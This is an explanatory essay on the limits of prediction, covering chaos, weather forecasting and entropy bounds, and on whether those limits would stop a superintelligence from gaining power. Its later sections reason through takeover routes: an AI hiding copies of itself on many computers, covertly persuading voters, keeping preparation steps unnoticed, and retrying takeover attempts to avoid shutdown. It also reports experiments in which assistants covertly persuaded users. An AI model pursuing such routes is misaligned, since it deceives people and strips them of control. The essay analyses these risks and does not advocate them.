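Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, the initial error is 0.25 degrees, and the forecast stops being useful when it is 4 degrees off. The error can double four times before then, so the forecast is useful for eight days. Measuring the initial temperature a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days (2 × log₂(1,000)). Adding another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement.

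Uncertainty can grow much faster. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that each time a pinball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk. To predict 24 bounces ahead, a player would have to know the ball's starting position to within a distance thousands of times smaller than an atomic nucleus.

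### Lorenz's stronger claim

Under the horizon formula, a forecaster can reach any horizon by measuring accurately enough. But in 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids, probably including the atmosphere, have a final limit. In such a fluid, two states that differ by a small error would become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

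The reason is that errors grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position of a storm system may take three days to double, but errors in its clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies within the clouds sooner still. These small errors then spread to larger scales. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives the example of a weather model that is accurate for seven days and divides the atmosphere into boxes. If errors at the next smaller scale grow twice as fast, halving the size of the boxes adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

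7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

In this example, no computer or network of instruments could extend the forecast beyond 14 days unless its measurements were perfect.

Palmer notes that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property, but simulations support part of the argument. When Tobias Selz and George Craig cut the initial errors in a physics-based weather model by a factor of 1,000, the remaining small-scale errors grew very rapidly.

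Other work suggests that large-scale errors sometimes matter more than small-scale ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the initial errors were largest at the largest scales, and concluded that such errors may often limit regional forecasts. If so, measuring large weather patterns better would help more than measuring tiny disturbances. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many motions can make the large-scale motion more predictable, although the atmosphere is only roughly two-dimensional.

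### A 30-day weather forecast made with hindsight

Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting daily weather at about two weeks. In some later simulations with almost perfect starting data, the limit was 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged these figures using GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather.

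They ran 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. They compared each one with the weather that followed and worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have made the forecast more accurate. Repeating this many times cut the average squared error at ten days by 86% and improved every forecast. For 61 starting dates, they tuned the starting conditions against 32 days of later weather. By a common standard, these forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and they remained significantly better than the untuned ones until day 33.

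Nobody could have issued these forecasts in 2020, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that such starting conditions exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in time.

The existence of such starting conditions is weaker evidence of predictability than it sounds. Suppose a program turns any starting number into ten simulated coin tosses. Someone who tries 10,000 starting numbers will almost certainly find one that reproduces ten real tosses already made, but this doesn't make real tosses predictable. The weather result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match. The adjustments also formed a physically plausible pattern, a stronger circulation of air in the tropics. But when the researchers put the same starting conditions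 into another neural network, Pangu-Weather, its forecast error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Many of the adjustments therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim (2026) strengthened this suspicion in a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%. They say they cannot tell how much of this is real correction and how much is overfitting, and that this makes them less sure that the 30-day result points to a longer intrinsic limit.

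They also tried accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. The accepted changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. These figures are probably closer to what better starting data could achieve, though the method still used hindsight.

GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz thought would set the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training data for such models leave out fast, small-scale motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather patterns without inheriting their errors, which helps to explain why they forecast so well. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version, which steps forward a day at a time, produced useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew more as Lorenz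 described, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this gap may arise because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each adding some error. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models also struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

Vonich and Hakim argued in 2025 that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, because their forecasts had followed the real weather. This is still possible, but forecasts fitted in hindsight cannot establish it. Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted have already moved from two weeks towards three, and the evidence for a month looks weaker than it did in 2025, so any specific limit in days is provisional.

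### A ceiling calculated from entropy

Some researchers have tried to calculate the maximum accuracy of prediction directly from records of behaviour, without knowing the rules that produce the behaviour. In the best-known study, published in *Science* in 2010, Chaoming Song and co-authors used three months of phone records to follow 50,000 people from one phone mast to another. They estimated the entropy of each person's movements, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is once the past locations are known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The typical person's next hourly location had an entropy of about 0.8 bits, which is as uncertain as a random choice between 1.7 places.

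A result called Fano's inequality converts entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. With S for the entropy, N for the number of possible places and Π for the largest possible share of correct predictions:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For example, with an entropy of 0.8 bits and 75 possible places, the ceiling is 93%, which is also the average that Song and co-authors reported.

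Like irreducible error, this ceiling applies to any intelligence, but only for forecasts made from the same record. A forecaster who could also read the person's calendar might do better than 93%.

The high figure is also less informative about human behaviour than it seems. If a commuter goes to work in the morning and home in the evening, always predicting "the same place as last hour" is right for 22 of 24 hours, or 92%, but misses both journeys. In 2017, Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard used location data from about 600 people in Copenhagen to estimate that the next new place someone would go could be predicted at most 71% of the time.

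The most serious problem is that researchers have to estimate the entropy from a limited record. Vaibhav Kulkarni and co-authors reported in 2019 that neural networks designed to remember long sequences had predicted people's movements more accurately than the calculated ceiling allowed. Nothing can exceed a true ceiling, so the calculation must have been wrong. The researchers concluded that the standard method misses patterns that extend over long periods, which makes movements look more random than they are. With 75 possible places, for example, estimating the entropy at 0.8 bits when it is 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 96% to 93%.

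*Predictability of Complex Systems* recommends using calculated ceilings to decide whether an algorithm is worth improving. If such a mistake made the ceiling too low, researchers would stop improving it too early.

### The argument that superintelligence is not omniscience

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue that even a superintelligence would not be very good at some tasks. Chaotic systems amplify every small uncertainty. Better instruments increase how far ahead anyone can predict only logarithmically, as in the horizon formula, and heat and quantum effects guarantee that some uncertainty always remains. Nobody can predict the details beyond a certain time, so extra intelligence is less useful for any plan that depends on them.

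The reasoning is sound for systems that are chaotic at every scale from atoms upwards, but most of the replies dispute how much follows from it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same argument would wrongly imply that humans cannot make plans. Heninger and Johnson avoid this objection by claiming only that intelligence has diminishing returns. But how fast the returns diminish depends on how many predictable patterns people have not yet found, and we cannot derive that number from chaos theory. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the web forum LessWrong adds that an AI could be far from omniscient and still far ahead of people, for example if it did the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal.

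Averages can also stay predictable after the details become unpredictable, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge. A standard example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting value to 15 decimal places can predict only about 50 steps. But for almost any starting value, x will be above 0.9 about 20% of the time in the long run.

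Weather forecasters use the same principle. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a neural network to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The network's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

Heninger and Johnson warn that the averages of more complicated chaotic systems can themselves change unpredictably. An insurer can usually predict the number of car accidents next year without predicting any one of them, but not if a pandemic unexpectedly keeps many drivers off the roads.

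Another LessWrong commenter argues that chaotic systems are easy to steer because small pushes have large effects. If errors double every two days, a deviation of 1 unit takes 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, to grow to 10 units. A controller who can measure the system to within 1 unit, push it by up to 10 units, and predict what each push will do can therefore keep it on course indefinitely by measuring and correcting it every six days.

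Steering is harder when the disturbances are small, fast or hard to reach. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that the controller must be able to make the same kind of changes as the disturbances, before the errors grow too large. If atomic-scale disturbances in the brain could change a person's decisions, steering that person completely would require atomic-scale corrections inside the brain. People may also resist, and can use randomness to make themselves harder to steer.

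Control doesn't always require such precision. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, even though its free motion is chaotic. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where it is easy to control, so they rarely need to predict 12 bounces.

### Is society chaotic?

AI Impacts considers traffic flow one of the clearest examples of chaos among groups of people. The evidence for chaos in financial markets is weaker, because chaos in prices is hard to distinguish from noise and traders would probably remove any pattern they could profit from. AI Impacts leaves open whether history is chaotic.

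Researchers have measured chaos more directly in nervous systems. In connected neurons from guinea pigs, errors doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of epileptic seizures, they doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so measuring a seizure a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only three to five seconds. But researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic, and nobody has shown that errors grow from the scale of atoms until they change decisions. Even if some do, many decisions would remain predictable. For example, we could still expect someone to go to work on Monday without being able to predict the activity of their neurons a second ahead.

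To measure how fast errors double in a society, researchers would need to observe it in nearly the same state many times and see how quickly its later states diverge. This is nearly possible for traffic, which follows similar patterns every weekday, but not for a situation like Europe in July 1914, which occurred only once.

A small cause can have a large effect even in a system that isn't chaotic. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A tiny change could have reversed the result, but only because the vote was so close to a tie. In a chaotic system, small differences grow from ordinary starting points too. In the Music Lab experiment, early luck made different songs popular in separate groups of listeners, but popularity then settled down and became easier to predict, which is not how a chaotic system behaves.

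In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (2025), the philosopher Simon Lohse rejects three arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, including one based on chaos, on the grounds that none fits the actual practice of social science. By prediction, Lohse means forecasting roughly how a society will develop, with some probability, rather than exactly what a group will do on a given day.

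One of Lohse's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which households of two types move if too many of their neighbours belong to the other type. Even mild preferences lead to segregated neighbourhoods. No simple formula predicts the resulting pattern, but a computer can simulate the moves much faster than people could make them. Having to simulate every step therefore does not by itself prevent prediction, if the forecaster knows the starting state and the rules well enough.

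Political forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Chaos would cause this, but so would unrelated new events that kept changing the course of politics. Measuring the present more accurately could help distinguish these explanations. In a simple chaotic system, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast horizon by the same amount of time. If new events cause most of the error, better measurement soon stops helping. None of the forecasting tournaments tested this, so the comparison between politics and the weather remains an analogy.

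## How much would these limits restrain a superintelligence?

Some writers conclude that the unpredictability of the distant future would remove much of a superintelligence's advantage over people. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) make this case in detail in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, responding to the fear that an AI with its own goals could outplan humanity as easily as a chess program beats a grandmaster, and so take control of the world.

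### The case for diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman distinguish tasks by how soon someone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and much of science, but they doubt that it would have a large advantage in long-term strategy, because they think the world is too unpredictable.

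A capable forecaster with plenty of data makes much smaller errors than a simple rule when predicting the near future. These errors grow as the forecasts look further ahead, until they are as large as the simple rule's. Beyond that point, extra ability doesn't improve the forecasts. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences can have large effects in companies and countries, not that these systems are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

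Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers runs one, and an AI runs the other. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could check the reasoning. The AI chief executive would do much better only if it could find strategies like a queen sacrifice in chess, which may make sense only to someone who has worked through a huge tree of moves and countermoves. In business, unexpected events would soon make most of such a tree irrelevant. They therefore think that people with good AI tools could hold their own against an AI that makes long-term plans. They accept that people using AI could still do great harm.

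Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses similar limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task and what else would hold the task back. For comparison, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The limiting factors he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, the laws of physics and constraints from humans. His example of intrinsic complexity is the motion of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Even an extremely powerful AI, he writes, could generally predict such a system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

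But Amodei does not expect these limits to make AI weak. He thinks intelligence will get around many of them over time, for example by building instruments to collect the missing data. In a follow-up essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

### Do leaders need to be brilliant?

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees, 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.6 for mayors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

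In the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one commenter replies that leaders would have moderate intelligence scores if other traits mattered too. Suppose success as an executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, and companies hire the top 1% of people by total score. Those hired average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in total score, but only 2.67 ÷ √10, or 0.84, in intelligence. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies, even though intelligence matters as much as any other trait. Someone 10 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in everything else would have a higher total score than 99.9% of people.

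The last step assumes that intelligence keeps helping at the same rate far beyond the human range, which is the point in dispute. The Swedish data include only humans, so they cannot settle it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reasonably concludes that the argument gives a reason to expect AI to have a smaller advantage in long-term planning, but that it does not show the advantage is close to zero.

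### Gathering data that no study had

How far ahead a forecaster can beat a simple rule depends on information as well as skill. In the Dutch births contest, asking people about their plans helped more than having government records on millions of others. A superintelligence that talked with much of the population every day, or had broken into their computers, would know about many plans that no researcher had asked about. This could improve its forecasts a lot, since missing information seems to cause most of superforecasters' remaining error.

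Amodei gives particle physics as an example of a field where better thinking cannot replace data. Physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Data about people are easier to collect, because phones and cameras already record much of what they do.

However, even complete data about the present would leave out later events. Suppose a year-ahead forecast has an R-squared of 0.5, with half of the remaining error due to facts that somebody already knows and half due to later events. Complete surveillance would raise R-squared to 0.75. It might remove nearly all the error from a one-day forecast, because there is little time for anything new to happen. Better data would therefore help a superintelligence most with the near future, so its power would depend partly on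 how much it could achieve with short-range forecasts.

### Reacting faster instead of seeing further

A decision-maker who can change course later has less need for long-range forecasts. Suppose a company wants its output to match demand, which moves up or down at random by about 1 unit a month. These are the average squared gaps between output and demand over a year:

| Strategy | Average squared gap |
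|---|---|
| Set output once, at the start of the year | 6.5 |
| Set a plan for each month at the start of the year, able to foresee half of the variance in every future change | 3.25 |
| Reset output every month to last month's demand | 1 |

The company that merely keeps up does much better than the one with an impossibly good long-range forecast. The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) studied this trade-off in *Prediction*, using a general model of how people adjust to a changing environment, and concluded that short-range predictions can partly replace long-range ones. According to Millner's 2018 conference abstract, short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when the distant future is very uncertain and changing course is expensive.

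A reply to Heninger's pinball essay on LessWrong extends the idea to controlling physical systems, arguing that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. In a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, magnetic fields confine a hot plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The control systems correct the plasma's motion before it goes far wrong, even though they are not very sophisticated.

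Speed can also defeat an opponent who chooses at random. The same reply mentions a rock-paper-scissors robot from the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan. It uses a high-speed camera to see which shape a person's hand is forming, then forms the winning shape. It doesn't need to predict the person's choice, so tossing a coin beforehand wouldn't help the person. Similarly, when the general picks a landing beach by tossing a coin, a superintelligence could see where the troops are moving and respond.

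Fast reactions help less when actions take a long time or can't be reversed. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person still has to wait for a factory to be built or a parliament to vote. It also couldn't easily recover from a failed coup, because the attempt would have revealed its intentions. Speed would probably help a superintelligence most in computer networks and financial markets, where it could make many small corrections before people noticed.

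### Choosing plans that need little foresight

Uncertainty compounds in a plan with many steps. If a plan has ten steps that must all work, each with an independent 80% chance, it succeeds only 11% of the time. Even if better foresight raised each chance to 90%, the plan would still fail about two times in three. This supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about complicated strategies.

A sensible planner would avoid such a plan. If it had three independent ways to reach the same goal, each with a 50% chance of working, at least one would work 87.5% of the time. Resources such as money, computing power and better technology are also useful in almost any future. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion therefore expects a superintelligence with no advantage in long-term planning to use simple short-term plans instead, such as breaking into many computers and installing hidden copies of itself.

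Barak replies that hacking is a well-defined task because anyone can check whether an attack works, so people could use AI systems without long-term goals to find weaknesses too. The original essay suggests such systems could also help people write much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. The argument then shifts from long-range prediction to whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, which the unpredictability of society cannot settle.

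A superintelligence could also gain power from an invention that would be useful whoever won the next election. Amodei thinks that extra intelligence would be very valuable in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could adapt it for editing genes. Smarter scientists might have noticed sooner, without predicting anything about society.

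Having several routes is less useful if one event can block them all. If there is a 30% chance that people discover what the AI is doing and shut it down, its chance of success with three routes falls from 87.5% to about 61%. Adding routes could even lower the AI's chance of success, because each one creates another opportunity for discovery.

### Influencing people instead of predicting them

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI cannot forecast geopolitics much better than trained people, it might still be much better than them at changing what happens. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about this too. They compare social manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where being much more intelligent than the dog is of limited use. A commenter replies that people are better at this than other dogs are, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

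Experiments now provide direct evidence on one form of influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The table shows how much agreement rose compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

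| Persuader | Increase in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had also helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

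The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from writing faster and writing more. It replied almost instantly, with about 294 words at a time, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. This suggests the AI did not understand its partners much better than a skilled person would, although a superintelligence might.

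Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

People in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant and, after four weeks, randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group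 used an ordinary assistant and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

By the end, the covert campaign had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation had moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert campaign's effect was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

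Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received its arguments, the campaign had only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were usually short, but people still noticed them. The covert group rated its assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

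A small average effect could still matter in an election. Suppose two candidates are tied in the forecasts, and the final vote share usually differs from the forecast by about 3 points. Moving 1% of voters from one candidate to the other would raise the second candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 63%. Open conversations that moved people by 21 points would have the same effect if about 5% of voters had one shortly before the election. Opinions about a well-known candidate are probably harder to change than opinions about basic income, and the other side could use AI too.

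Neither campaign would need to predict how any particular voter would react, because average effects are enough. These experiments provide little evidence about persuading one particular person, such as a general, to join a coup. AI Impacts argues that if brains are chaotic, an AI could not simulate someone accurately enough to test thousands of messages and pick the one certain to work. The AI could still bribe or threaten the general, as human plotters do.

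### When small advantages add up

Influence and foresight may both give only a small advantage in any one decision. Whether that matters depends on how many decisions there are. Suppose someone wins 54% of bets at even odds, which is a smaller edge than any of Alexander's three anchors implies. The expected number of wins in n bets is 0.54n, and the standard deviation is √(0.54 × 0.46 × n). For 1,000 bets, that gives 540 wins, with a standard deviation of about 16. The bettor needs at least 501 wins to be ahead, so 540 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the break-even point:

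| Independent bets | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The gains can also compound. Long-run growth at these odds is highest when the bettor stakes 8% of current wealth each time. A bettor who starts with $1 million and does this would typically have about $25 million after 1,000 bets.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy raises a related objection in the LessWrong discussion. In many chaotic systems that stay within fixed bounds, the effects of the starting point eventually disappear, but resources and technology have kept growing for a long time, so an early advantage may last. Barak replies that simple rules are best for predicting such long-run trends, and that the rest is noise. This may be true of a country's total wealth without being true of who will own it. A trader with a small edge, for example, can become rich without forecasting economic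 growth any better than a straight-line extrapolation does.

The calculation depends heavily on the bets being independent. If the results of any two bets have a correlation of only 0.05, then 1,000 bets are worth about 20 independent ones, because:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 20

The chance of being ahead then falls from 99% to about 64%. In politics, a war or recession can affect thousands of decisions at once, so correlations of this size seem likely.

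Some ways of gaining power resemble a long series of bets. An AI could make many trades, run many businesses or try to persuade many people, and most failures would do it little harm. Other investors would eventually copy its methods or refuse to trade with it, but it might be very rich by then.

A coup or a war is more like one large bet, because a failure could end the whole attempt. Secret preparations can be even riskier, since every step has to go unnoticed. If each step has a 98% chance of escaping notice, the chance that 50 steps all do is only about 36%. The same AI could therefore be almost certain to accumulate money but likely to fail if it tried to take control by force. It could improve its odds by first spending the money on equipment and allies.

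### Rivals face the same uncertainty

People opposing a superintelligence would also have to deal with accidents, missing data and unpredictable voters. One commenter on Heninger's essay writes that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". By this argument, a superintelligence could be wrong about a third of the time and still beat humans if they were wrong more often.

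Suppose an AI predicts the outcome of yes/no events correctly 60% of the time and its human rivals 55% of the time, with independent errors. The AI is right and the rivals are wrong in 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.40 × 0.55 = 22%, so the AI is right in 55% of disagreements. If the events were predictable enough for the AI to be right 95% of the time while the rivals stayed at 55%, it would be right in 94% of disagreements. The more accurate predictor has the advantage, but a low ceiling on accuracy limits how large that advantage can be.

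Luck helps the weaker side in a single contest. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses that even the worst team in a sports league might beat the best one about 10% of the time, whereas an ordinary chess player has almost no chance against a leading program. But luck tends to cancel out over many contests. Someone betting against the 54% bettor wins 46% of single bets but has less than a 1% chance of being ahead after 1,000. People facing a superintelligence would therefore do better if the outcome depended on a few large, unpredictable events than on many small transactions.

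People could also make up for weaker foresight by responding to changes more quickly, which a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggests could cancel out a cleverer opponent's moves. This would work only where people did respond faster than the AI, perhaps because they controlled the power supply to its computers.

People would also have a head start over a superintelligence, because they begin with armies, factories, courts and control of the electricity grid. Another commenter on Heninger's essay notes that in the board game Go, even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who began with enough extra stones. The reply in the same discussion is that many people are trying to give AI systems as many of those advantages as they can.

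Chance may help whichever side can survive more failures. An AI's attempt to take control with a 5% chance of success will probably fail, but 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If people would notice the first failed attempt and shut the AI down, it would get only one. If it had hidden copies on many computers, or if people could not tell that an attempt had taken place, it might get all 20. People can recover from most mistakes in dealing with AI, but not from permanently losing control, so one successful attempt could matter more to them than many failed ones.
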